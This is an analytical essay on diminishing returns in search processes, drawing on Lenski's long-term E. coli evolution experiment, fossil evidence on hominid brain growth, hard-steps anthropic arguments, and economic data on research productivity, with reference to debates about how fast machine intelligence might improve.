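In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the results. With *w* as average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* as generations, the hyperbola is

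*w* = 1 + 0.7007 *t* / (*t* + 4431),

and the power law is

*w* = (0.00515 *t* + 1)^0.0950.

The hyperbola levels off at a fitness of 1.70. The power law has no ceiling, but once *t* is large, each doubling of time raises fitness by only about 7 percent. Both curves fit the data well, but the power law fits better. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* repeats the comparison with a different measure of fitness per generation and also favours the power law.

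The curves differed more clearly in how well they forecast later data than in how well they fit the data. When Wiser and his co-authors fitted them to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later gains and the power law predicted them accurately. Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on 10,000 generations that neither had been fitted to, running more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine populations.

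| Generations | Gain forecast by hyperbola | Gain forecast by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Whole interval | 1.3 percent | 3.9 percent | 5.1 percent |

The hyperbola failed badly. The power law also predicted too little gain over the whole interval, though chance would produce a miss at least that large about one time in thirty (*p* = 0.035). The three of the nine populations with raised mutation rates gained 5.9 percent on average, but they don't account for the excess, because the other six still gained 4.7 percent.

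This result rules out a fitness ceiling at 1.70 but not a much higher one, because the power law rises so slowly that its predictions remain plausible for a very long time. At a million generations, it predicts a fitness of only 2.25. Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, the predicted growth rates would be within the range that some bacteria already achieve.

As in computer chess, the name of the curve depends on the unit. Good and Desai measure fitness on a logarithmic scale, so they describe its growth in the same flasks as logarithmic.

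Frozen samples from the experiment now extend more than 20,000 generations beyond these measurements and can be used to test the two curves. Barrick (2025), in *Return of the coli*, reports that the experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after 7,000 generations in Texas. The team froze the samples for generation 82,500 in November.

### Counting the improvements within reach

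Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the density of improvements in Lenski's ancestral strain and its descendants. They used transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into a genome and usually disable the gene they land in. They obtained more than 100,000 different insertions for each set of strains, let the mutants compete in the experiment's own medium, and tracked each mutant's share of the population by sequencing. This gave them the distribution of fitness effects, which is the share of mutations with each size of effect, from harmful through neutral to beneficial.

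The table follows one population. A second one, with a different set of early mutations, gave very similar results.

| Strain | Fitness gain so far | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 6.8 percent | 20.5 percent |
| Generation 2,000 | About 25 percent | 4.3 percent | 21.0 percent |
| Generation 15,000 | About 50 percent | 3.2 percent | 19.6 percent |

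In a separate experiment, Couce and colleagues compared the ancestor with strains from generation 50,000 and counted only benefits above 3 percent. The share was 0.9 percent in the ancestor and 0.5 percent in the evolved strains. The two experiments used different methods, so their figures don't form one series, but the share fell by about half in each.

Improvement slowed much more than that. According to the fitted power law, fitness rose by 26 percent in the first 2,000 generations and by 1.2 percent in the 2,000 generations after generation 15,000, a slowdown of about twentyfold. The number of improvements within reach is therefore a poor guide to how fast a search will go. The size of each improvement matters more. A mutation with half the benefit adds half as much to fitness and is half as likely to escape early loss by chance, so its expected contribution is a quarter as large. If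 the number of helpful mutations halved, a fall in their average benefit to about a third of its earlier value would explain the rest of the slowdown. Couce and colleagues did find that the upper end of the distribution shrank. It also became exponential, as some theories predict for a population that is already well adapted.

The set of helpful mutations changed almost completely. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9 percent still helped the strain from generation 2,000. Most had become neutral, and 17 percent had become harmful. About 90 percent of the insertions that helped the later strain had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether finding improvements makes new ones possible. In this experiment it did, but fewer mutations helped the later strain than had helped the ancestor.

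One reason for the turnover is redundancy. The beneficial insertions often fell in the same operons, which are groups of neighbouring genes that a cell switches on together. Once one mutation has shut down a wasteful process, a second mutation that would do the same gives no further benefit.

Couce and colleagues also asked which of the ancestor's possible improvements the twelve populations later acquired. The benefit of disabling a gene was only weakly correlated with how often mutations in that gene appeared later (*r* = 0.26). The size of the target, which determines how often a helpful mutation occurs there, was a much better predictor (*r* = 0.71). The populations mostly acquired the improvements that were easy to find, even when better ones existed.

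Insertions sample only some of the possible mutations, because they rarely have a subtler effect than breaking a gene. Mutations that disable genes made up more than half of the adaptive changes early in the experiment but only about a quarter in the long run. The measured density therefore represents the early search better than the later one, and may miss many small refinements that were still available at generation 50,000.

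### Following improvements from birth

Biologists make the mutations in insertion libraries. To catch mutations that arise by themselves, Levy and co-authors (2015) gave yeast cells barcodes, short random DNA sequences that each cell passes on to its descendants. Sequencing the population at intervals shows how common each barcode is. When a cell acquires a beneficial mutation, its family begins to outgrow the others. How fast it does so gives the size of the benefit, and extending its growth curve backwards gives the date of the mutation. A family with an advantage of 5 percent per generation grows about 150-fold relative to the others in 100 generations.

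Barcodes reveal many beneficial mutations that older methods miss. *An improved algorithm for inferring mutational parameters from bar-seq evolution experiments* explains that sequencing the genomes of a few evolved cells finds only the mutations that became common, which tend to be those that arose early or have large benefits. A history of successful inventions has the same bias. Kuo and Kryazhimskiy (2025) write in *A Bayesian filtering method for estimating the fitness effects of nascent adaptive mutations* that barcodes let researchers follow around 100,000 families of cells and detect up to thousands of new beneficial mutations in one experiment, including many that will never take over the population.

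Kuo and Kryazhimskiy also found that the standard method for analysing such data, which Levy and Jamie Blundell developed, can be biased under some conditions. Sequencing counts are noisy, small families grow and shrink by chance, and each family's competitors are improving too. So even in the most favourable setting, the estimated density depends partly on the statistical method.

### When the same mutation is worth less

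A mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations the cell carries, which biologists call epistasis. In diminishing-returns epistasis, a beneficial mutation helps a fitter strain less than it helps a weaker one. Khan and colleagues (2011) found this pattern in the first five mutations to take over one of Lenski's populations. Couce and colleagues point out that those five were unlikely to show worse interactions, such as a beneficial mutation becoming harmful, because they had already survived natural selection as a combination.

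Chou and co-authors (2011) engineered the bacterium *Methylobacterium extorquens*, let it evolve for 600 generations, and found diminishing returns. *Epistasis from functional dependence of fitness on underlying traits* describes their explanation, in which the beneficial mutations either improved the cell's metabolism or reduced the burden of making proteins. A simple model that subtracted the burden from the benefit predicted the fitness of strains with several mutations. *Mapping the Fitness Landscape of Gene Expression Uncovers the Cause of Antagonism* (Chou, Delaney and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in the same species, the mutations with the largest benefits on their own lost the most when combined with others.

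Bottlenecks can have the same effect. The review *Epistasis* describes simulations of a metabolic pathway in which one enzyme keeps improving until the next enzyme in the chain limits growth. Improving the first enzyme further then adds little growth, much as in McNerney and colleagues' model of machines, where the slowest-improving component holds back the rest. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (Reddy and Desai, 2021) shows that diminishing returns appear even in a very general model, so the pattern may not need a special explanation in each organism.

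*Epistasis and evolution* reviews many experiments in which the less fit of several related strains adapted faster. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could depletion, if the fitter strains had already used up the best mutations. One of these experiments, by Kryazhimskiy and co-authors (2014), used yeast strains that differed by only a few mutations. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* fitted several rival models to Kryazhimskiy's data, which cover about 500 generations, and could not reject any of them.

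A better test is to put one mutation into many strains and measure what it does in each. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* did this for yeast growing in the poison arsenite. Three kinds of mutation account for almost all of ordinary yeast's adaptation to arsenite, and two of them are losses of a gene. The researchers deleted these two genes in 464 strains that grew at very different speeds in arsenite. They concluded that the fitter strains adapted more slowly because of diminishing returns rather than a shortage of good mutations.

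### Three explanations for one curve

Good and Desai show how diminishing returns could produce Lenski's curve. Let *X* be fitness on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that every mutation's benefit shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*X*/2*c*), where *c* is a constant. The speed of improvement depends on the square of the benefit, for the reason given above, so

d*X*/d*t* = *v* *e*^(−*X*/*c*),

where *v* is the initial speed. The solution is *X* = *c* log(1 + *vt*/*c*), which is the logarithmic form of the power law. Wiser and his co-authors had proposed this explanation in 2013, in a model that also included competition between mutations. Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*, later gave that model a fuller mathematical treatment.

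However, two different mechanisms lead to the same curve. In one, mutations don't interact, but each can be used only once. Those with large benefits spread first, leaving smaller ones. If the ancestor had a few large improvements available and a great many small ones, using them up would be enough to match the record over 50,000 generations, even though fitness would eventually reach a ceiling. The other mechanism is Kauffman and Levin's uncorrelated landscape, with fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. There the improvements stay the same size on average, but their number falls as *e*^(−*X*/*c*), which leads to the same equation.

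Good and Desai simulated all three mechanisms and found that each could reproduce the fitness record. To tell the mechanisms apart, they used a second record, the number of mutations the bacteria had accumulated. By generation 40,000 there were about 60. At most about 28 of these could be neutral mutations that had spread by chance, so at least 30 were beneficial.

| Explanation | Predicted count of beneficial mutations | Comparison with the record |
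|---|---|---|
| Depletion without interaction | Rises in a straight line | The real count slowed after generation 10,000 |
| Uncorrelated landscape | Rises as the logarithm of time, to between 6 and 7 by generation 40,000 | Far too few |
| Diminishing returns | Rises as the square root of time | Closest, with small systematic errors |

The predictions in the table ignore competition between mutations, but simulations that included it gave the same ranking. Diminishing returns is therefore the best of the three explanations. However, the version that Wiser and his co-authors proposed can match both records only if beneficial mutations that raise fitness by more than 1 percent occur at over a quarter of the rate of all point mutations. Good and Desai call this wildly unrealistic. Limiting the largest benefits makes the figures more plausible but doesn't remove the errors in the predicted mutation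 count.

They preferred a two-stage history in which, after an early period of steeply diminishing returns, mutations accumulate steadily from a distribution that no longer changes. If that is right, returns in the second stage are linear, and both curves fitted in 2013 give wrong predictions for the distant future. The gains that Lenski and colleagues measured between generations 40,000 and 60,000 showed no slowdown, as the two-stage history predicts. But the power law predicts a slowdown of only 0.4 percentage points between the two halves of that interval, and nine populations are too few to detect a difference that small.

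The population called Ara+1 doesn't fit a uniform rule of diminishing returns, under which the least fit population should improve fastest. It had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000, yet it gained only 2.5 percent over the next 20,000 generations, the least of the nine populations. It also had unusually many mutations caused by insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that these crude changes may have left fewer opportunities for refinement.

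*Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* gives the conjecture some support. Across Lenski's populations, samples with more insertion-sequence mutations had higher fitness in the first 4,000 generations and lower fitness from generation 5,000 onwards. This is only a correlation, but it suggests quick gains can reduce the later returns to a search.

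### A hundred times as many mutations

In three of the nine populations, the rate of point mutations had risen about a hundredfold. This is the closest thing in the experiment to a sudden increase in the number of researchers. In one of them, Ara−1, the rate rose after about 21,000 generations. By generation 60,000, Ara−1 had produced as many mutations as an ordinary population would in about 3.9 million generations. If fitness depended only on the number of mutations produced, then under the power law Ara−1 would be about 2.6 times as fit as the ancestor, compared with 1.7 times for an ordinary population.

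The actual advantage was much smaller. The three populations were the fittest of the nine at every date that Lenski and colleagues tested, but the standard deviation of fitness across all nine was about 5 percent, so the three can have led the other six by no more than about 10 percent on average. An ordinary population would gain 10 percent by evolving for about 2.7 times as long. A hundredfold increase in effort per generation therefore had at most the same effect as a roughly threefold increase in time. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a *λ* of at most about 0.2 or 0.3.

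Harmful mutations explain part of this weak response, because a cell that mutates a hundred times as often also suffers more damage. Competition between beneficial mutations, called clonal interference, explains another part. These bacteria reproduce without sex, so two helpful mutations that arise in different cells can't combine in one descendant. One cell's descendants eventually displace the other's, and the displaced mutation is lost unless it occurs again.

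Such contests are unavoidable in a large population. The descendants of a single cell with a 5 percent advantage per generation need about 340 generations to make up half of a population of 30 million. During the first 10,000 generations of Lenski's experiment, successful mutations accumulated at about one every 330 generations, so new beneficial mutations kept appearing before earlier ones had finished spreading.

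*Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* recorded these losses directly in yeast. In three populations that evolved for 448 generations, only one lineage took over completely, and it carried four mutations. More than a third of all the mutations detected had died out by the end. Of the 74 mutations involved in this competition, 53 were in genes that had mutated more than once, so many of the lost mutations were duplicates.

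Competition reduces the value of extra simultaneous effort, but it doesn't by itself make progress slow down over time. If the distribution of fitness effects stayed the same, competition would waste a similar share of mutations in every generation, and fitness would rise in a straight line. In the simulations in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, more competition made the long-run curve steeper when mutations didn't interact, and made no difference to its growth when they interacted strongly. Crowding and genetic damage could account for the whole difference in returns between Ara−1 and an ordinary population, even if both had the same improvements within reach. An analyst who compared the two by plotting fitness against the number of mutations tried would see returns collapse and might attribute this to depletion.

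### What the flasks leave out

Lenski's team keeps the environment as constant as it can. This makes the curve easy to interpret, because no new materials or customers arrive to replenish the supply of improvements. It also means the curve provides little evidence about searches whose surroundings keep changing.

The goal is also unusually simple. The bacteria only have to grow faster than their neighbours on a little glucose, and one number measures how well they do it. Gains in that number may partly carry over to other conditions. *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (Udekwu and Marx, 2026) discusses a new study of evolved yeast in which growth in other environments was fairly predictable, apparently because the mutations affected only a few underlying traits. A technology that has to satisfy many users at once may not depend on so few traits.

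Human inventors can also combine their discoveries. If one mechanic improves the injector and another improves the piston, the next engine can include both changes, whereas the bacteria would lose one and have to evolve it again. The low value of *λ* in the flasks therefore probably overstates how much effort is wasted when many people work on the same technology at once, except where they duplicate each other's work.

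Sixty thousand generations is a short time in the history of life, and most of the recorded changes modify what the ancestor could already do. The main exception is that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium from the start and which none of the others can use. Lenski and colleagues had to leave this population out of the curve because the standard competitions no longer measure its fitness properly, so the curve does not show the returns from gaining a new source of food.

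## Fossil brains and the evolution of human intelligence

Lenski's team can estimate how many mutations have arisen in its bacteria, and Couce's team could count the improvements still available to them. For human intelligence, researchers have to infer both output and effort from dated skulls, stone tools and traces of fire alone. Yudkowsky still made this record central to his 2013 case that machine intelligence could improve very quickly, because human evolution is the only completed search for human-level intelligence that anyone can study.

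### The argument from the hominids

Yudkowsky's argument starts from three hominids, a term used here for humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. They are *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright; the larger-brained *Homo erectus*; and *Homo sapiens*. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each new improvement in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first, but it was shorter.

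One could object that these three points are arbitrary, and that the first stage may have contained ten times as much improvement as the second. Yudkowsky replied that the record as a whole, including brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, looks either linear or moderately faster than linear, though he admitted that this was hard to quantify.

He also assumed that the search had worked the same way throughout. Mutation, recombination and selection operated on early mammals much as they did on hominids, with no innovation in between as important as the invention of sex. He concluded that returns to selection on intelligence had not fallen steeply. A mind that could improve itself at similar returns would then improve faster and faster, because each gain would increase the effort it could put into the next.

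A further argument depends only on whether brains grew or shrank. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were nearly useless, selection would shrink the brain and use the energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue still improved thinking, and that better thinking still improved survival and reproduction. The inference is reasonable, but easier access to energy would have had a similar effect. Hominids who found richer food could have supported larger brains even if each added gram was less useful than the one before.

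### The missing rivals

If returns fell steeply, latecomers should find it easier to catch up. Chimpanzees should have had time to develop simple strings of words during the long period our ancestors took to get from those to full grammar. Yudkowsky compared intelligence with poison, which millions of species have without any being far ahead. He took the dominance of a single species through intelligence as a sign that returns had stayed high.

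This argument assumes that other lineages were under similar selection and that the successful ones survived. Chimpanzees may have had little use for better language, given how they lived. As for survival, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) write in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all the other hominids, and are now the dominant tool-user. The Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, were once close rivals. If the first species to develop technology usually eliminates its competitors, it will be alone whatever the shape of the returns curve.

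### How small a useful mutation can be

Yudkowsky also used population genetics to put a limit on how far returns could have fallen. Suppose the carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the rest of the population. For small *s*, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and if it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. The table uses a population of 100,000 and generations of 25 years.

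| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 percent | 768 | 19,000 |
| 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent | 7,675 | 192,000 |
| 0.03 percent | 0.06 percent | 76,753 | 1.9 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.03 percent that arose in *Homo erectus* 1.8 million years ago would still be spreading today. Yudkowsky argued that useful mutations must therefore have continued to give a substantial advantage, because otherwise hominids would hardly have evolved.

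However, *s* measures a mutation's effect on the number of offspring, not on intelligence. Suppose a typical mutation came to add only a tenth as much intelligence as before, while intelligence became ten times as important for having children. Then *s* would stay the same, and mutations would spread just as quickly despite adding less intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this could happen if everyone prefers the mate who seems even slightly smarter, because a tiny difference in ability would then bring a large reproductive advantage.

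The formulas also apply to a single new mutation that starts in one individual. Traits such as brain size depend on many genes, and selection can raise the average by making existing variants somewhat more common, without any of them spreading to everyone.

The same arithmetic limits how many improvements can build on one another. There are 72,000 generations in 1.8 million years, enough for about 94 mutations with a 3 percent advantage to spread one after another. A species that reproduces sexually can spread many mutations at once, but only if none of them depends on another having spread first. Yudkowsky thought the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain instead of a new organ because even very intense selection could not have built deep new machinery in the time available.

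### What the skulls show

Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) provide the best recent test of his claim about brain size in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They collected 285 measurements of cranial capacity, the volume inside the skull, from about seven million years of evolution. A simple chart of volume against date mixes growth within each species with differences between earlier and later species, so they estimated the two separately. They also adjusted for body mass, because larger species tend to have larger brains. They ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, disputed classifications and rival family trees.

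They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species over time. After accounting for this growth and for body mass, they found no further tendency for later species to have larger brains. This contradicts the theory that brain size jumped in brief episodes and then stayed the same for long periods. Growth was also faster in more recent lineages. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in the Neanderthals.

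The record therefore does show accelerating growth, as Yudkowsky said. But Puschel and colleagues reject a single constant pressure on all hominids and interpret the different growth rates as different intensities of selection. They consider the acceleration consistent with a feedback between larger brains and more complex culture, technology or language, with each favouring the other. If effort was also rising, the acceleration could reflect rising, constant or falling returns.

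The data are also thin. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no individual body mass estimate, so the researchers assigned each one a value at random from the estimates for its species. Only eight of the 21 species had more than ten skulls. Earlier studies variously concluded that growth was gradual, that it came in bursts, that it did both, or that the pattern could not be determined. Puschel and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to mixing the two kinds of change. Their main results held in every alternative analysis they tried, including one that checked whether two small-brained late species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, behaved differently from the rest.

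### Does volume measure ability?

If brain volume rose from 600 to 1,350 cubic centimetres between early *Homo erectus* and modern humans, it slightly more than doubled, so plotting the logarithm of volume would bend the curve only slightly. Plotting ability instead could change the curve's shape completely, but nobody knows how ability rose with volume.

Among living people, brain size is only weakly correlated with measured IQ. Yudkowsky gave a correlation of about 0.3, which means differences in size account for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. Some of the correlation may come from childhood nutrition or disease, which can affect both brain size and IQ.

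Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in how the brain works. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he argued that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, *Homo sapiens* would probably have evolved much sooner. This weakens his use of the brain-size record, because if most of the improvement was in organization, volume leaves out most of the output. Brain tissue also consumes energy, so volume is more like an input, such as computing power, than a measure of what the brain achieves. Brain growth is some evidence that organization was improving, but it doesn't show how quickly.

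Achievements are no better a measure. People have landed on the moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are many more people, and they can pass on what they learn. Much of the human advantage may have come from crossing a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate. No species can cross that threshold twice, so a further improvement in brains might bring a much smaller gain. Yudkowsky replied that a species as young as ours has probably only just crossed it. For example, people still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. That is plausible, but the growth record can't show how much more there is to gain from sharing knowledge.

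### Why years do not measure selection

We can infer little about effort from the dates, as a rough calculation shows. If average brain volume rose by 750 cubic centimetres over 1.8 million years, it rose by about 0.01 cubic centimetres per generation. That is 0.0001 standard deviations, if the standard deviation of brain volume among adults was 100 cubic centimetres.

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection by multiplying the share of the variation that parents pass on by the difference between the average parent and the average of the whole generation. If half of the variation in brain volume is heritable and the 1 percent of adults with the smallest brains have no children, average volume will rise by about 0.013 standard deviations per generation. That is roughly 130 times the rate in the record, and it would produce the whole increase in about 14,000 years, provided that new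 mutations kept up the supply of variation. Selection would match the actual rate if only the one adult in 20,000 with the smallest brain had no children.

Selection for larger brains could therefore have been absent for most of the period, or it could have been strong in every generation but almost exactly offset by the disadvantages of a larger brain, such as its energy needs and the danger of giving birth to a large-headed baby. In the second case, brain size would have stayed close to an optimum that moved slowly as hominids changed their way of life. The record would then show how fast the optimum moved, but not how hard it was to find improvements.

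Yudkowsky accepted that selection on intelligence had almost certainly increased. As hominids did more with their brains, competition between them depended more on who had the better brain. He also recognized that this increase makes returns to selection lower than returns to time. Suppose that his two stages, of 3.2 and 1.8 million years, produced equal gains in intelligence.

| Selection in the later stage, compared with the earlier | Effort behind the later gain, compared with the earlier |
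|---|---|
| Equally intense | 0.56 times |
| 1.8 times as intense | About the same |
| 10 times as intense | 5.6 times |
| 1,000 times as intense | 560 times |

He argued that the upward bend in the record is consistent with selection having intensified while returns stayed linear. In this example, returns stayed linear only if selection became about 1.8 times as intense. He mentioned a thousandfold increase as a possibility worth considering, but then the same gain would have required hundreds of times as much selection in the later period. He replied by pointing to limits on small mutations and on how many can build on one another, but neither limit measures how much intelligence each mutation added.

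Other measures of effort give the opposite result. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total, of which humans before agriculture had fewer than 10^18. If effort means the number of neurons under selection, the human lineage received less than a ten-millionth of it and its returns look extraordinarily high, though most selection on the other animals was not for intelligence.

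### A new target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered another explanation of the hominids' rapid progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution had not previously selected for the abilities that make humans so powerful, such as designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture. Being slightly better at these would have done little for a chimpanzee. Simple changes that would greatly improve these abilities could therefore have remained unused until hominids began to live in ways that rewarded them.

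A workshop that has spent twenty years making its engines more powerful, without ever measuring fuel consumption, is in a similar position. When it starts to work on fuel economy, the first few months will probably bring large savings, because the earlier work used up few of the easy ways to save fuel. Plotting the savings against all twenty years would wrongly suggest that returns accelerate late in a search.

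If Christiano is right, the hominid record shows the steep beginning of a new curve, so it provides little evidence about returns after a long search for the same abilities. His explanation also fits the large gap between humans and chimpanzees, since selection hardly favored these abilities in chimpanzees. However, it doesn't by itself explain why brain growth kept accelerating, because a new supply of easy improvements should make progress fast at first and slower later. The explanation fits the fossil skulls only if selection also kept intensifying, or if each advance in culture made further changes to the brain worthwhile.

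### The sample contains only successes

Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this observation selection effect with two possibilities. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

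Whether our existence favours the first possibility depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or 1,000 people exist, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms if there were ten people, but would have only a 1 percent chance if there were 1,000, so the smaller group is now 100 times as likely as the larger. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours the larger group by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

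The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. If you treat yourself as a random member of all evolved civilizations, you learn nothing from the fact that your ancestors became intelligent, because every member's ancestors did. If you also treat your existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, you favour easy evolution by about 10^1000 to 1, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Under the same rule, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us would become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that counts even if you accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption.

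Species outside our own ancestry offer evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because our existence guarantees only that our own ancestors evolved complex brains. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became capable tool users after their lineages split from ours. The path from a primitive nervous system to this level of ability therefore can't have required extraordinary luck at every stage.

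In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret these cases. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. Second, getting from the level of a crow or chimpanzee to ours may require a rare step. Third, the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which all its descendants inherited. Eyes show how the third could happen, because they evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

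### Hard steps

The dates of major events are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as the Sun lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. If it usually took far longer, it would rarely evolve at all, but the few successes would tend to come late. Carter thought the second explanation more likely, and proposed that our evolution had depended on one or two "hard steps", necessary events whose average waiting time is long compared with the time available.

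Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequences with Hanson's example of picking locks. Suppose one lock takes ten hours to pick on average and another takes 100 hours, but you hear only from people who picked both within one hour. Either lock's chance of opening in any given minute is low and nearly constant over the hour, so among the people who succeeded, both locks took almost the same time on average, even though one is ten times as hard. In the same way, the time a hard evolutionary step took on Earth is almost no evidence of how hard it was.

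It does provide evidence about the number of hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of the *m*th of *n* hard steps, on planets that complete them all, as

*m* *t*_h / (*n* + 1),

where *t*_h is the length of time the planet can support complex life. The steps are on average evenly spaced, and the more there are, the closer the last one comes to the end. If humans are the last step, *n* follows from how far through the habitable period we appeared, although the dates vary so much between planets that the estimate is rough. With a habitable period of ten billion years, our appearance after 4.5 billion implies about one hard step. More recent models of the Earth put the period at five or six billion years, which raises Watson's estimate to between three and six.

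The model also limits how much luck could have affected the hominid record. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last produced human intelligence. The chance that any of the other three fell within the last six million years, roughly the time since our split from chimpanzees, is about 0.4 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step in that period. Observer selection could explain one very lucky event, but not a long series of small improvements that all came unusually fast. So the gradual growth that Puschel and colleagues found is probably close to the normal pace of evolution under those conditions.

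Yudkowsky went further and argued that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to include even one hard step. Whether this is right depends on when the wait for the step began. If only *Australopithecus* could have taken it, a wait of a few million years would be surprisingly short, since hard steps usually take hundreds of millions of years each on planets where intelligent life evolves. But if many kinds of large-brained animal could have taken it, the wait began long before hominids existed. A hard step could then have come at the very end of that wait, shortly before there were people intelligent enough to ask about it.

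### A planet that was not ready

Carter's argument assumes that nothing else delayed our appearance. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. In this alternative, humans appeared late because the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for them and for some of their necessary predecessors, such as complex cells and animals. Each of these could evolve only after the environment had changed enough, which took geological ages.

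Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that happened only once must have been improbable. They surveyed eight publications that proposed hard steps, and all eight included the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. One of the usual criteria for a hard step is that it happened only once. Eyes that form images, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't have been very difficult. But a trait can also look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. The extinction of the other hominids shows how easily this could mislead someone who counted only living species. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have disproved it.

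Watson keeps the hard steps but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, for example, evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of such delays from both our arrival date and a habitable period of 5.5 billion years puts our arrival three quarters of the way through the remaining time, which implies three hard steps. Watson's own model gives two or three.

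Observations of planets around other stars could help decide between these theories. Watson expects astronomers to find atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but probably none with the oxygen levels that came later, because few planets would have completed the necessary steps. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find the full range from early to modern atmospheres, according to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration. That result would also mean that the billions of years before the first animals mostly reflect how slowly oceans and air changed, and are little evidence of how difficult it was to find the design of an animal.

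## Research and industry: are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have used company and government records of research spending to estimate how much progress each researcher produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across American industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. In its best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

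Bloom, Jones and colleagues were testing an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If that were true, a government could raise the growth rate permanently by paying for a fixed number of extra researchers. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, would also never change. The test treats every idea as a percentage improvement, so an idea that adds 1 percent counts the same in a rich economy as in a poor one. In their 2017 working paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", they call this a convenient definition and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

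### Counting researchers from budgets

They measure effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and call the result the effective number of researchers. Spending on laboratory equipment counts as the number of people the same money would have employed. A researcher paid half the average income counts as half a researcher, so hiring less able people doesn't inflate the figure, as long as pay reflects ability.

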